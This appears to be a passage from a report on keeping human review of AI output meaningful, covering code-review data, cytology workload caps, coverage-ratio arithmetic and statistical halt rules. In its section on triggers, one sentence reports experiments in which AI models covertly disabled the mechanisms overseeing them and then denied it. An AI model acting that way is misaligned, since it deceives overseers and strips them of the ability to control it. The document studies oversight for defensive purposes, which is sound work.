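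This comparison also shows why rejections fell from 15 to 3 in the earlier batch of 1,000 code changes. If the AI still makes 20 serious faults per 1,000, the reviewers are missing most of them. The office needs an error rate that doesn't depend on those reviewers, so somebody else has to check a random sample thoroughly without seeing the reviewers' decisions. That check is expensive, and the error rate it produces goes out of date when the model or the mix of cases changes.

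A high override rate does not prove that review is good. Reviewers may override 40 correct outputs and miss all 40 errors, or change the wording of a letter but leave the wrong decision in it. If the office sets a target of 4%, reviewers will probably meet it, mostly with trivial overrides. The rate is more useful as a warning when it is too low than as a target.

If a reviewer records her judgment before she sees the AI's recommendation, the office can see what she thought on her own, which gives a cleaner comparison. Ghanem cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people commit to an answer first reduced their reliance on the AI. The method suits a loan application or a scan better than AI-written code, where the AI's output is what is being reviewed. A code reviewer could still write down what the change ought to do before she reads the AI's explanation.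 Reviewers who find this tedious will enter "approve" every time and wait for the AI's answer, so the office should check whether the first judgments ever vary.

An office can also ask its reviewers how thorough their reviews are. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 41% felt pressure to review faster that often. The survey covered one company and about 9% of those invited replied, so the percentages may not be typical. Self-reports also miss reviewers who wrongly think they are being thorough. Still, asking anonymously takes little effort and reaches people who wouldn't admit in a meeting that they had been skimming.

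### What happened to code review as volume grew

He and colleagues had unusually complete records of a review process under growing pressure, covering 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged changes within twelve months, and they roughly reached that target in the tenth month. The total volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

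The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues distinguish reviews with a written comment from silent approvals. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Silent approvals stayed near 50% of all changes, so the decline in human review came entirely from reviews with comments. Among changes that a human reviewed, the silent share rose from about 56% to about 69%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84% of changes.

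Silence doesn't prove that nobody read the change, because a careful reviewer may have nothing to add. Some evidence also suggests that reviewers didn't just approve AI's work without checking it. He and colleagues compared changes that the company had labeled as AI-made with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-labeled changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The figures showing a decline in review across the company also track only one firm over time, with no comparison group. The estimate of AI's effect on output did have one, made up of developers who weren't using the tools.

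Bodkin and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in merged changes to open-source AI projects run by 224 organizations. They compared early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026, using between 54,000 and 162,000 changes per quarter. The share of changes formally reviewed by a second person stayed around 80% when no AI use was detected. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower when AI use was detected, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. For 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, the share was about 50% in early 2024 and later fell below 30%. Among projects active throughout, it fell to a median of 40% for these accounts.

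The number of comments fell much more sharply than the number of reviews. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had in early 2024, before the study detected any AI use. On other changes the figure was 46%. Part of the drop may come from longer changes. Someone who leaves four comments on a 200-line change and four on a 500-line change has made the same effort each time, but the rate per line has fallen by 60%. Each line still gets less attention, though AI code may also contain more lines that need none. The study detected AI use in 17% of changes and treats that as a minimum, so the other changes surely include some AI-written code.

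Bodkin and colleagues warn that such figures have no clear threshold below which understanding has failed, and that stable figures don't prove good understanding. In their data, the share of ordinary contributors' changes that received a review held steady at 80% while comments per line fell by half, so an organization that tracked only the share would have missed the decline. A high comment count is also weak evidence of careful review, because reviewers who know their comments are being counted can write "looks good" under everything.

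### Why merge and revert figures barely moved

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of reverts declined slightly. Quality may have held up, perhaps because the automated reviewers caught mistakes, but neither figure can show that it did.

Reviewers help determine the merge rate. If they approved every change without opening it, nearly all changes would merge, so a high rate is what a failed review would produce. Reverts depend on someone noticing a problem, tracing it to a particular change and undoing that change instead of writing a fix, so an undiscovered security hole causes none.

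Growth in volume can also make a problem's share of the total fall even as the problem occurs more often. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026 reverts per developer had risen to about 1.4 times their earlier number and all changes per developer to about 1.8 times. The company was undoing more changes, even though reverts made up a smaller share of the total. They also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-labeled changes afterward. In the week after an AI-labeled change, authors opened a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests that they were mostly just busier. The data didn't include which files each change touched, so nobody could tell which fixes repaired which changes.

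Speed is perhaps the most misleading figure. The time within which 90% of merged changes were finished peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes that received a commented human review, the equivalent time was about 63 hours before the growth in volume, peaked at about 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall turnaround had improved because fewer changes went through that kind of review, but a manager with only the overall figure would have reported that the team was catching up with its work.

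Seeding a few dozen faults at that company in 2024 and again in 2026 could have shown whether reviewers had become worse at finding errors. The records alone can't show this.

### If checking means doing the work again

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that for many tasks no indicator can make human review meaningful, because the idea of such review is incoherent. Their example is policing, where a traditional narrow tool might give an officer a risk score with a known error rate, and the officer adds what the tool doesn't know. A general-purpose model writes the whole analysis, such as a summary of a long case file. To find an error in it, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out. An officer who already knows it didn't need the summary, and one who works it out repeats the work the AI was supposed to save.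 An officer who does neither can't meaningfully review the summary.

The paper is a preprint that argues from principle and doesn't measure any reviews. Its strongest argument is about omissions. An officer can find false statements in a summary quite quickly by checking each sentence against the file, but she has to read the file itself to discover that the summary left out a witness. As Relins and Birks point out, a text can mislead even when each part of it is correct.

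Checking something sometimes takes much less work than producing it. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check and far longer to solve. Software has many such checks, and Ghanem would give AI more freedom wherever an independent tool can test the property that matters. He cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities. But a tool tests only what someone has specified, so a test showing that a program doesn't crash doesn't show that it does what the customer wanted. Relins and Birks mention a study in which AI-written code often passed its automated tests and was still unfit for use. There may be no such tool for a witness summary or a welfare assessment.

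Another reply is to accept that checking means repeating the work, and to do it only for a sample. If 1,000 summaries need half an hour each, redoing all of them takes 500 hours and redoing 50 takes 25. Ghanem expects that at high volume, auditing a sample well will catch more than asking people to approve every item, though he presents this as a hypothesis. Sampling also fits what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, which means looking for patterns across many outputs so that someone can redesign or retrain the system. An office can use a sample to judge whether the process as a whole is sound, but sampling doesn't protect a person whose case was wrong and wasn't in the sample. It therefore suits decisions that the office can reverse before they do much harm.

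Reviewers can also leave the details to machines and concentrate on purpose and design. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% said their reviews had moved in this direction, and some interviewees welcomed it. This answers part of the objection, since reviewers can judge whether a change solves the right problem without rewriting it. But more than half of respondents said they now spend more effort on that judgment. The approach also relies on the machine having dealt with the details, and if the checking tool is related to the one that wrote the code, both may miss the same errors. Ghanem reports that taking a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131 in one study. In another, combining different models gave less than half the improvement that fully independent errors would have produced.

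These replies show that Relins and Birks claim too much if they mean all work by general-purpose AI. They are probably right about open-ended analysis that no tool can test, where a mistake is hard to undo and the worst errors are omissions. Reviewing that work takes nearly as long as doing it from scratch. An office that budgets much less time for review should be able to show what share of planted errors its reviewers catch at their actual reading speed, and those errors should include missing facts as well as false ones.

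## Limiting how much one reviewer may check

Once an office knows how long a proper review takes, it can work out how much one person can check in a day and cap the work at that amount. US laboratories that read cervical smears have worked under a cap like this for decades, and their experience shows how to write one and how it can fail.

### The capacity condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the requirement in one line:

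V × L ≤ C

The coverage ratio is C / (V × L), where V is the number of items that arrive for review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each item needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. When the ratio falls below 1, reviewers find a smaller share of the errors.

An office may not notice from its own figures that overloaded reviewers are missing more errors. Suppose 2% of items contain an error. At 1,000 items a month, reviewers catch 80% of the errors, or 16 of 20. Volume then doubles with no extra reviewers, and they catch only 40%, or 16 of 40. The office sees the same 16 caught errors as before, although the number missed has risen from 4 to 24.

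Some of the evidence that time pressure makes review worse comes from outside AI. US patent examiners get fewer hours for each application after certain promotions. In a study that Naito cites, Frakes and Wasserman found that after these promotions examiners searched less and granted more patents, and that the patents they granted were less valid on average.

Naito's main result concerns growth. He assumes that the load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage each year, while hiring and training add a fixed number of hours. Take a team with 100 hours of reading a week and 150 hours of reviewer time. The reading grows by 30% a year and hiring adds 15 hours a year. After two years the team needs 169 hours and has 180. After three it needs 220 and has 195. In general, the load overtakes capacity at the time t when

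(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at),

where g is the annual growth of the load, s is the starting coverage ratio and a is the capacity added each year as a share of the starting capacity. For this team t is about 2.35 years. A larger s or a only delays the crossing, because the left side compounds and the right side doesn't.

The delay before reviewers are overloaded again can be short. If capacity is otherwise fixed and the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years, the time the load takes to double (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. If the load triples in a year, doubling the reviewers delays overload by less than eight months. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the volume of changes tripled in little more than a year. Slowing the growth does more. Cutting it from 30% to 15% a year almost doubles whatever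 time remains.

Naito calls the condition an "uncalibrated hypothesis". Nobody has measured the ratio at which review stops working in any of the fields he discusses, and he has no direct evidence on whether the time needed per item is growing. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show how long the load in a particular office will keep compounding. Naito also designed the model for institutions that have to accept work from anyone, such as patent offices and journals. A bank or software company decides how much its AI produces, so it can meet the condition by producing less.

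### The limit on cervical slides

In a Pap test, a cytotechnologist, or screener, examines a slide of cells from the cervix under a microscope, looking for abnormal ones. Most slides are normal, so the work puts the same strain on attention as checking the output of an AI that is usually right. According to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* article about "Pap mills", laboratories that rewarded screeners for rushing, helped lead to a federal law on laboratory quality the following year. Before the law, some laboratories paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

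The rule that followed is section 493.1274 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It combines several limits:

- Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory where they work.
- They must take at least eight hours over those 100 slides, and the maximum shrinks in proportion for a shorter day. Someone who screens for four hours may examine 50.
- A supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener, no higher than 100, based on how well that person performs.
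- The supervisor reassesses the personal limit at least every six months.
- The 100-slide maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".

The time requirement matters as much as the daily total, since 100 slides in eight hours is one every 4.8 minutes. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector whom Paxton interviewed, notes that a laboratory could in theory break the rule with only one slide a year if it read that slide in four minutes. An office that copied only the daily total would let a reviewer approve sixteen code changes in the hour before a release if she had approved none earlier that day.

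A uniform cap set for the average reviewer is too high for about half of reviewers, and the personal limit corrects for this. Under the federal rule, a supervisor who finds that someone misses too much at 100 slides can set that person's limit at 80, and the laboratory must then follow that limit.

### Counting slides that a machine has already screened

Since 2003, laboratories have been able to use devices that scan each slide and select small areas, called fields of view, for the screener to look at. One device selects 22 fields and another selects 10. The screener reports the slide as negative if all the fields look normal, and examines the whole slide if any looks abnormal. This is similar to an AI-supported process in which the AI directs the reviewer's attention.

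The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved labels that allowed up to 200 slides a day on one device and 170 on the other. The labels didn't explain how to count a slide that needed both kinds of examination, so laboratories counted in different ways. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) reports that government inspectors also found that both devices had trouble identifying unsatisfactory slides and some types of abnormal cell. In 2010 the FDA and the agency that inspects laboratories settled on a single counting method. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016) gives the time that each weight implies.

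| What the screener examines | Counts as | Time implied |
|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| The whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

Suppose a screener looks at only the selected fields on 100 slides, and at both the fields and the whole slide on another 40. Her total is 100 × 0.5 + 40 × 1.5 = 110, which is over the limit. That is 528 minutes of work in a 480-minute day. The original labels for both devices would have allowed 140 slides.

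The weights also give her a reason to look less closely. A screener who never goes beyond the selected fields may screen up to 200 slides a day, while one who examines every slide in full has to stop at 66. Tarik Elsheikh, a pathologist writing in CAP Today, reports that full examinations became rarer as workload rose, and that screeners then found fewer abnormalities. Under the American Society of Cytopathology recommendations he presents, screeners should therefore examine in full at least 15% of machine-screened slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal slides if that is higher. An office that counts reading only an AI's summary as half a review, and reading both the summary and the source file as one and a half, would need a similar minimum.

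Slides also vary much less than most AI output. Two code changes can differ a hundredfold in length, so the number of changes would be a poor measure of the work involved. Naito proposes scoring each submission on countable features, such as its length and number of references, and comparing the scores with recorded review times. No one has yet validated a combined score of this kind. Until someone does, an office is probably better off budgeting reviewer hours directly and moving whatever doesn't fit to the next day.

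### What the number 100 rests on

Gutierrez, presenting for the FDA, attributes the federal maximum to expert consensus. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that the original numbers "were just decided upon without any scientific backing".

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 cytotechnologists. For slides examined in full, the median time is consistent with a limit of about 100 a day. A limit based on the 75th-percentile time would have to be lower. But the screeners were already working under the rule, so these times may be shorter than they need to find what is there. Gutierrez also describes a proposal to give each screener personal weights that the system updates every few weeks from her recent performance. If those updates depended mainly on speed, a screener who began to skim would get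 a higher limit. The proposal might keep the weights within a fixed range, which would contain the problem but not remove it.

Professional bodies have asked for a lower limit than the federal maximum, which has stayed at 100. The American Society of Cytopathology recommended in 2011 that laboratories using the devices average no more than 70 weighted slides per screener per day, with at most seven hours of screening. Gagnon reports that four other professional organizations had endorsed the figure by February 2012. Elsheikh argues in CAP Today that faster screening cancels out the extra sensitivity the devices provide. Roberson (2012), in a public comment on behalf of cytotechnologists, asked for flexibility because the rule is older than automated screening.

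New York has a stricter limit of 80 gynecologic slides a day, although a laboratory director may approve up to 96 for a screener with a good record. New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes raising the limit to 100 and removing the special approval. For a screener who spends 6.5 hours at the microscope, the maximum would rise from 65 slides to 81. The Wadsworth Center, the department's public health laboratory, invited comments on its *Laboratory Standards* page until September 4, 2026. The state does not appear to have adopted the change. It amended its laboratory regulations on September 2, but the Wadsworth Center says those amendments mainly concern permits and the qualifications of laboratory directors, and its summary doesn't mention slide limits.

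Moriarty suggests a better way to set the limit, in which a laboratory first decides what share of abnormal slides it wants to find, then sets the limit at the workload where screeners find that share. If the laboratory wants to find 95% and screeners do so at 40 slides a day, the limit is 40. An office can do the same for AI output by measuring its reviewers' catch rate at several workloads. The resulting limit may be lower than the office wants, since Moriarty considers 40 slides a day very low compared with what many US laboratories do.

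A limit based on consensus can still be useful. Moriarty credits much of the improvement in cytology since 1988 to workload limits and repeat checks of earlier slides. She thinks these have done much more than the mandatory proficiency tests, because the tests use unusually clear slides and screeners have mostly become better at taking them. This is one expert's judgment, but it is a reason for an office to set a cap before its catch-rate data are perfect.

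### How laboratories applied the limit

Moriarty sees a danger that managers will treat the limit as a quota, despite the ban on targets. The personal limits also seem to have lost much of their purpose. Bredt estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had the maximum limit, so the six-monthly reassessment rarely lowered anyone's. A supervisor needs to make an effort and have some courage to tell an experienced colleague to handle less work than everyone else. An office could avoid this by starting new reviewers on a low limit and raising it only when their results justify it.

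Laboratories also missed breaches. Bredt told Paxton that he had never inspected a laboratory that had caught its own staff screening too many slides. Laboratories checked whether anyone had passed 100 in a day, but their forms didn't include the number of slides per hour worked, so he found the breaches himself with a calculator. Missing a breach is less excusable in an AI-supported process, because the software that hands out the work can calculate this rate before it assigns the next item.

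When someone exceeds the limit, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide that person read that day, including those read before reaching the limit. This goes further than a fine, because it treats the whole day's work as unchecked. The same consequence would suit an office whose reviewers exceed their hours, although the office would need spare reviewers to do the second reading.

### Choices when the load is too high

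An office whose coverage ratio has dropped below 1 can hire reviewers, accept less work, check only the riskier items, let AI do some of the reviewing, or stop the process. The developer with thirty changes and eight hours to read them can serve as the test case.

A second reviewer would give her team 16 hours to do 15 hours of reading. If the load grew by 30% a year, it would exceed that capacity after about three months. Hiring also depends on finding someone suitable, and a new reviewer takes time to learn a large codebase. Hiring works best when the load has jumped once and then leveled off.

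Admitting less work means that the team accepts only sixteen changes a day, the number the reviewer can read properly. Naito shows that a cap on review time protects the reviewer however much work arrives, but the queue can still grow. If thirty changes keep arriving each day, fourteen go unreviewed, and after a five-day week seventy are waiting. The people who produce the work therefore need a limit too, such as a weekly allowance for each team. Some institutions have started to set such limits. Naito reports that in 2026 arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, limited each submitter to two submissions a month.

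A limit on the number of items encourages people to put more into each one. When the European Patent Office introduced higher fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. If a software team were limited to sixteen changes, those changes would probably get bigger, and oversized changes were already the most frequent problem in the survey by Newman and colleagues. The measure that respondents most often placed among the two that had helped them most was having authors review their own changes first, at 27%. Only 11% chose blocking changes above a certain size, and the same share chose assigning more people or hours to review. The survey didn't test whether any of these measures led reviewers to catch more errors.

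The office can lower the load by requiring a full read of only the riskier changes. If ten of the thirty changes affect payments or security, the reviewer can read those in full in five hours and spend the other three on a sample of the rest. Many reviewers already do something like this privately, and 36% told Newman and colleagues that they assess risk to decide how much attention a change deserves. But the log then still shows all thirty changes as reviewed. If the office makes it a rule, it can record which changes nobody read and decide who accepts that risk. Sorting by risk has also become harder. One interviewee used to read less closely when he knew the author wrote reliable code. He now gives every change the scrutiny he would give an intern's, because he can't tell how much of it the author has looked at.

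Of these choices, only a halt can be used the same day to keep unreviewed work from taking effect without new staff or a new sorting rule. It adds no reviewing capacity, so it only holds the work back while the office puts one of the other remedies in place. If the office can cut the intake to sixteen changes within hours, it may not need to halt.

### Replacing human review instead of stopping

Letting AI review the AI's work is the most tempting choice because it seems to remove the limit on review capacity. Some people would go further and drop human review. Newman and colleagues cite researchers who have declared the end of code review, and companies whose AI agents develop software with little or no human involvement. One of these companies, StrongDM, tells its agents that humans must not review the code.

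There is a serious argument for removing a human review that catches almost nothing. Such a review still delays the work and lets everyone downstream believe that somebody has checked it. Removing it sacrifices little protection and makes clear that the work is not being effectively checked. Stopping the process instead can do harm, for instance by delaying a security fix. Human reviewers also tire. One interviewee said he had suddenly lost the patience to read line by line. Among developers who use AI for review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse.

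The same survey gives reasons for caution. 54% of respondents said AI comments missed at least one important issue at least half the time. Among reviewers who used AI, 46% worried at least half the time that relying on it had made their own review insufficient. These are opinions, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate. The Debian project, which maintains a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organization, both require a human to review every change, citing security and the need for someone to be responsible.

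Naito objects that an AI reviewer can also be wrong, so someone must check it, and the chain ends with a person who has limited time. This is right if that person is responsible for each item. But it would go too far to conclude that nobody may rely on an imperfect checker, since laboratories already rely on devices that miss some abnormal cells. People can find out how good the AI reviewer is by planting errors and fully rereading a random sample, which takes a fixed amount of their time even if the volume grows.

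A better objection is that the number of errors can rise even when the error rate falls. Naito gives the example of an agency whose applications triple because of AI while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. Even if the AI reviewer makes fewer mistakes per item than a tired human, the office still has to estimate how many errors will get through at the new volume and decide whether it can tolerate them.

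The cytology devices are a useful precedent because they replaced only part of the human work. A person still looked at selected fields on every slide, and examined the whole slide if the device failed to select any. Before approval, the manufacturers had to study both the accuracy of machine-assisted screening and the workload it allowed. Despite these precautions, inspectors found weaknesses in both devices after they came into use, and regulators had to change how laboratories counted the work.

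Replacing human review with an AI reviewer is therefore reasonable for work that a separate tool can test, or where mistakes are easy to undo, once the office has measured what the AI reviewer misses. The office must also stop telling customers and regulators that a person checks each item, and it can't make this change where the law requires a person to do so. An office that has just discovered that its reviewers can't keep up will rarely have those measurements. It has to collect them while the process is halted or running at a volume that people can check, because otherwise it would be relying on an untested reviewer.

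## Choosing the evidence and the numbers that trigger a halt

A cap on reviewer hours protects against overload, but review can also fail when reviewers have plenty of time. A stop rule needs other triggers for those cases, and the law gives little guidance on choosing them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the term "epistemic triggers" for the evidence that justifies stopping a system. Perez finds that the suspension duty in the EU's AI Act does not specify what evidence a suspension requires. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping.

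The example from here on is an invented software team with ten reviewers, who each review for four hours a day. A proper review takes 20 minutes, so the team can check 120 changes a day, or 600 in a five-day week.

### Four kinds of trigger

A load limit is the easiest trigger to apply. The team stops when the work needs more reviewer time than is available, meaning the coverage ratio is below 1. If 180 changes arrive in the morning, the team lead knows before lunch that 60 of them can't get a proper review that day, and can stop the work without accusing a reviewer of anything. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer, level of risk and period. When the load exceeds it, the organization has to slow the AI's output, pause less important agents or add reviewers. They point out that reviewers can be overloaded without anyone noticing long before a particular failure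 gets through, so a load limit can trigger a halt before any harm is visible.

How long items have been waiting in the queue is a useful second measure of reviewers' workload. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how long it takes to flag a problem in an AI agent's work, then to review the flag, then to fix the problem. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review 50 a week, the last flag would wait nearly two years. But neither measure can detect a reviewer who has enough time and skims anyway.

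A measured fall in the catch rate shows that reviewers are skimming, whatever their reason, and tests of this kind already carry consequences in another field. Pistillo and colleagues note that US clinical laboratories face sanctions if they don't process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. They also report that nobody has published a comparable test of the people at the leading AI companies who review what AI monitors flag. The drawback of measuring the catch rate is that a small team needs at least a week to collect enough results.

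Reviewers often know much sooner that something is wrong, so their own statement that they can't check the work should count as a trigger. Pistillo and colleagues quote an AI developer's admission that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". But reviewers may keep quiet, or may wrongly believe that they understand the work. Reid and colleagues describe a test that helps with the second problem. The office picks some finished work and asks reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where somebody could have intervened. Reviewers who can't do this weren't in a position to check the work, even if nobody complained.

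The fourth trigger is missing evidence. If the office skipped this week's test, or its records don't show which documents the reviewer had, it doesn't know whether the review works. Without this trigger, a manager could avoid a halt by postponing the test. Nuclear operators can't put off their equipment tests indefinitely for the same reason. A gap in a log could also be deliberate. In some experiments Perez describes, AI models covertly disabled the mechanisms that oversaw them and denied it afterward. These experiments used artificial situations, and a gap will usually have an ordinary explanation, but the office has to find out what it is. A broken server shouldn't stop a process that works for days, so a short grace period before the halt makes sense.

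A rule needs several triggers because each misses failures that another would catch. When the number of changes jumps by half, the load limit trips the same morning. When reviewers have time but have stopped concentrating, only the catch rate falls. When a new model starts writing code that nobody can follow, the reviewers notice first, and the catch rate may still look fine because the planted faults came from the old model. When the person who runs the test leaves and nobody takes over, the only sign is that the results stop arriving.

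### From tolerated harm to a required catch rate

The number of serious faults that get through a review is

escaped faults = volume × fault rate × (1 − catch rate).

This is the same quantity Naito writes as Vp(1 − d). If 2% of the team's 600 weekly changes contain a serious fault and reviewers catch 80% of those, 600 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 2.4 faults escape each week. If volume rises to 900 and the catch rate falls to 60%, 900 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 7.2 escape, so escaped faults triple when volume grows by half. Counting caught faults would again not reveal the problem, since that count rises from 9.6 to 10.8 a week.

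Turned around, the formula gives the catch rate that the office needs:

required catch rate = 1 − tolerated escapes / (volume × fault rate).

If the team can tolerate 2.4 escaped faults a week, it needs to catch 80% of faults at 600 changes a week and 87% at 900. The required catch rate therefore rises as each reviewer has less time per change. If a better model halved the fault rate, catching 60% would be enough at 600 changes.

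Somebody still has to decide how many escaped faults are tolerable. If a fault only wastes working time, the office can start by comparing the time review takes with the time it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) does this for an AI reviewer that checks figures in financial drafts. The reviewer's instructions counted each look at a source as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. A full check took nine looks, or 27 minutes, so it saved time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The software team spends about 33 hours reviewing 100 changes and catches 1.6 faults, which is about 21 hours per fault caught. If an escaped fault usually takes less time than that to repair, the review takes more time than it saves. This comparison isn't enough when a fault harms somebody else, such as a customer whose data leaks. In that case a named person has to choose the number and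 be able to defend it to the people who bear the risk.

In the same experiment, the AI reviewer caught a third of the planted errors with one look and all of them with nine, and each extra look added less than the one before. If people's reading followed a similar curve, cutting the review time per change from 20 minutes to 13, as 900 changes a week would require, should lower the catch rate by less than a third. A fall from 80% to 60% would be consistent with that, but the experiment didn't involve people, so the team would have to measure its own reviewers.

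An 80% catch rate may be hard to reach. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. At a catch rate of one third, 8 faults a week would get past the software team. AI reviewers' catch rates vary widely. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging everything.

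The requirement is based on how much harm the team can tolerate, so a team that scores 33% on its first test should not lower the requirement to 30% to pass. It should instead accept fewer changes, find another safeguard, or not run the process.

The kind of error the team plants also matters. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which he had made by deleting something from the paper. The physicians missed omissions about as often as other errors, so AI reviewers may be particularly weak at catching them. A team that relies on both kinds of reviewer should plant omissions and report the results for them separately, because a good score on wrong figures could otherwise hide a poor one on missing facts.

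Planted faults may also be easier to catch than the AI's own. If Ghanem's ratio ρ is 1.6, as in the earlier example, reviewers who catch 80% of planted faults catch only 68% of real ones, and 3.8 real faults escape each week instead of 2.4. Reviewers would have to catch 87.5% of planted faults to stay within the team's limit. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rest of this section assumes a ratio of 1.

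### A halt rule from 40 planted faults

Suppose the team plants 40 faults a week, about four per reviewer. Reviewing them takes a little over 13 of the team's 200 weekly review hours, so the team must either add those hours or review only 560 real changes. If the reviewers catch 80% of faults, they will find 32 of the 40 on average, but they may find 30 or 35 in any one week by chance, so the halt rule has to distinguish chance variation from poor reviewing.

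One standard way to do this is the 95% Wilson interval, which gives a range of true catch rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. It behaves better on small samples than the simpler textbook formula. For a measured rate p from n planted faults, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The team halts when reviewers catch 27 or fewer out of 40. For 27 catches, the interval runs from 52.0% to 79.9%, which is entirely below the required 80%. For 28 catches, the upper end is 81.9%.

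A team that is reviewing properly, with a true catch rate of exactly 80%, would be halted by mistake about twice a year, because the binomial distribution gives a 4.3% chance of 27 or fewer catches in a week. This is higher than the 2.5% expected from the low end of a 95% range because catches come in whole numbers and unusually low scores are somewhat more common than unusually high ones. If the true rate has dropped to 60%, the chance of a halt in any given week is 87%, which is the rule's power to detect a decline of that size.

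Both figures assume that all 40 faults are equally hard to catch and that missing one doesn't make missing another more likely. Neither assumption will be quite true, and unusually hard batches will cause more false halts than the calculation suggests. The team can make false halts rarer by catching more faults than it is required to. At a true catch rate of 85%, a false halt would occur about once in four and a half years.

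The rule is also lenient. If reviewers catch 32 of 40 planted faults, the interval runs from 65% to 90%, so the process continues even though the team may well be below its 80% requirement. A stricter rule would let the process run only while the whole interval lay above 80%, which takes at least 37 catches. Some would say the process should bear that burden of proof, but a team with a true rate of 80% would fail in 97% of weeks. If the possible harm is grave enough to justify the stricter rule, the team needs far more than 40 planted faults, or reviewers whose true rate is well above 80%.

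A team average can also hide one reviewer's failure. If one reviewer stopped reading and the other nine still caught 80%, the team would halt in only about 28% of weeks. Four planted faults in one week are too few to judge a reviewer by, but someone who has missed all twelve over three weeks probably needs help or a rest.

### Adding up several weeks

The weekly rule is much weaker against smaller declines. If the true catch rate falls to 70%, 1.2 more faults escape each week, but the chance of a halt in a given week is only 42%. Perez points out that AI agents can reach a harmful result through a series of small steps that each look sensible, and concludes that triggers have to detect patterns that are not visible in any single step. Triggers for a review that gets slowly worse have to do the same.

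The team could pool its results and judge them every four weeks. With 160 planted faults, the whole Wilson interval lies below 80% when reviewers catch 118 or fewer. A team whose true catch rate is 70% would then halt 87% of the time, and a team at 80% would halt by mistake 3.3% of the time. Four separate weekly tests would detect the decline about as often (89%), but they would have a 16% chance of causing at least one false halt. The pooled test is better on these figures, though the team may have to wait four weeks for a result.

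A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, avoids most of the waiting. Factories use such charts to notice when a machine is drifting out of adjustment. The team keeps a running score and updates it every week:

new score = old score + faults missed − 10, and never below zero.

A team that catches 80% of the faults misses 8 of 40 on average, and a team that catches 70% misses 12. The 10 is halfway between, so the score stays near zero while reviewing is good and climbs once reviewing gets worse. The team halts when the score reaches 6. Suppose reviewers catch 28, 29, 28 and 28 of the 40 faults in four consecutive weeks. None of those results triggers the weekly rule, but the 12, 11, 12 and 12 misses raise the score to 2, 3, 5 and then 7, so the team halts in the fourth week.

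At a steady catch rate of 80%, the running score would reach 6 about once in 111 weeks. After a fall to 70%, it would reach 6 in three and a half weeks on average. If the team judged each week separately, it would have to set the halt at 25 or fewer catches to make false halts that rare, and it would then take more than five weeks on average to notice the same fall. The team can use the running score together with the 27-catch rule, which responds faster to a collapse, but it should then expect between two and three false halts a year.

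### What a false halt and a missed halt cost

Perez uses an escalator to illustrate the two ways to get a stop wrong. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of one in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button without cause can also injure people, because the steps stop suddenly under everyone on them.

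Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm involving AI, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody had stopped the system. This suggests that missed stops are common when AI does harm. The reports can't show how common needless stops are, because a collection of harmful incidents wouldn't normally include needless stops where no harm was done.

For the software team, the choice of number sets the balance.

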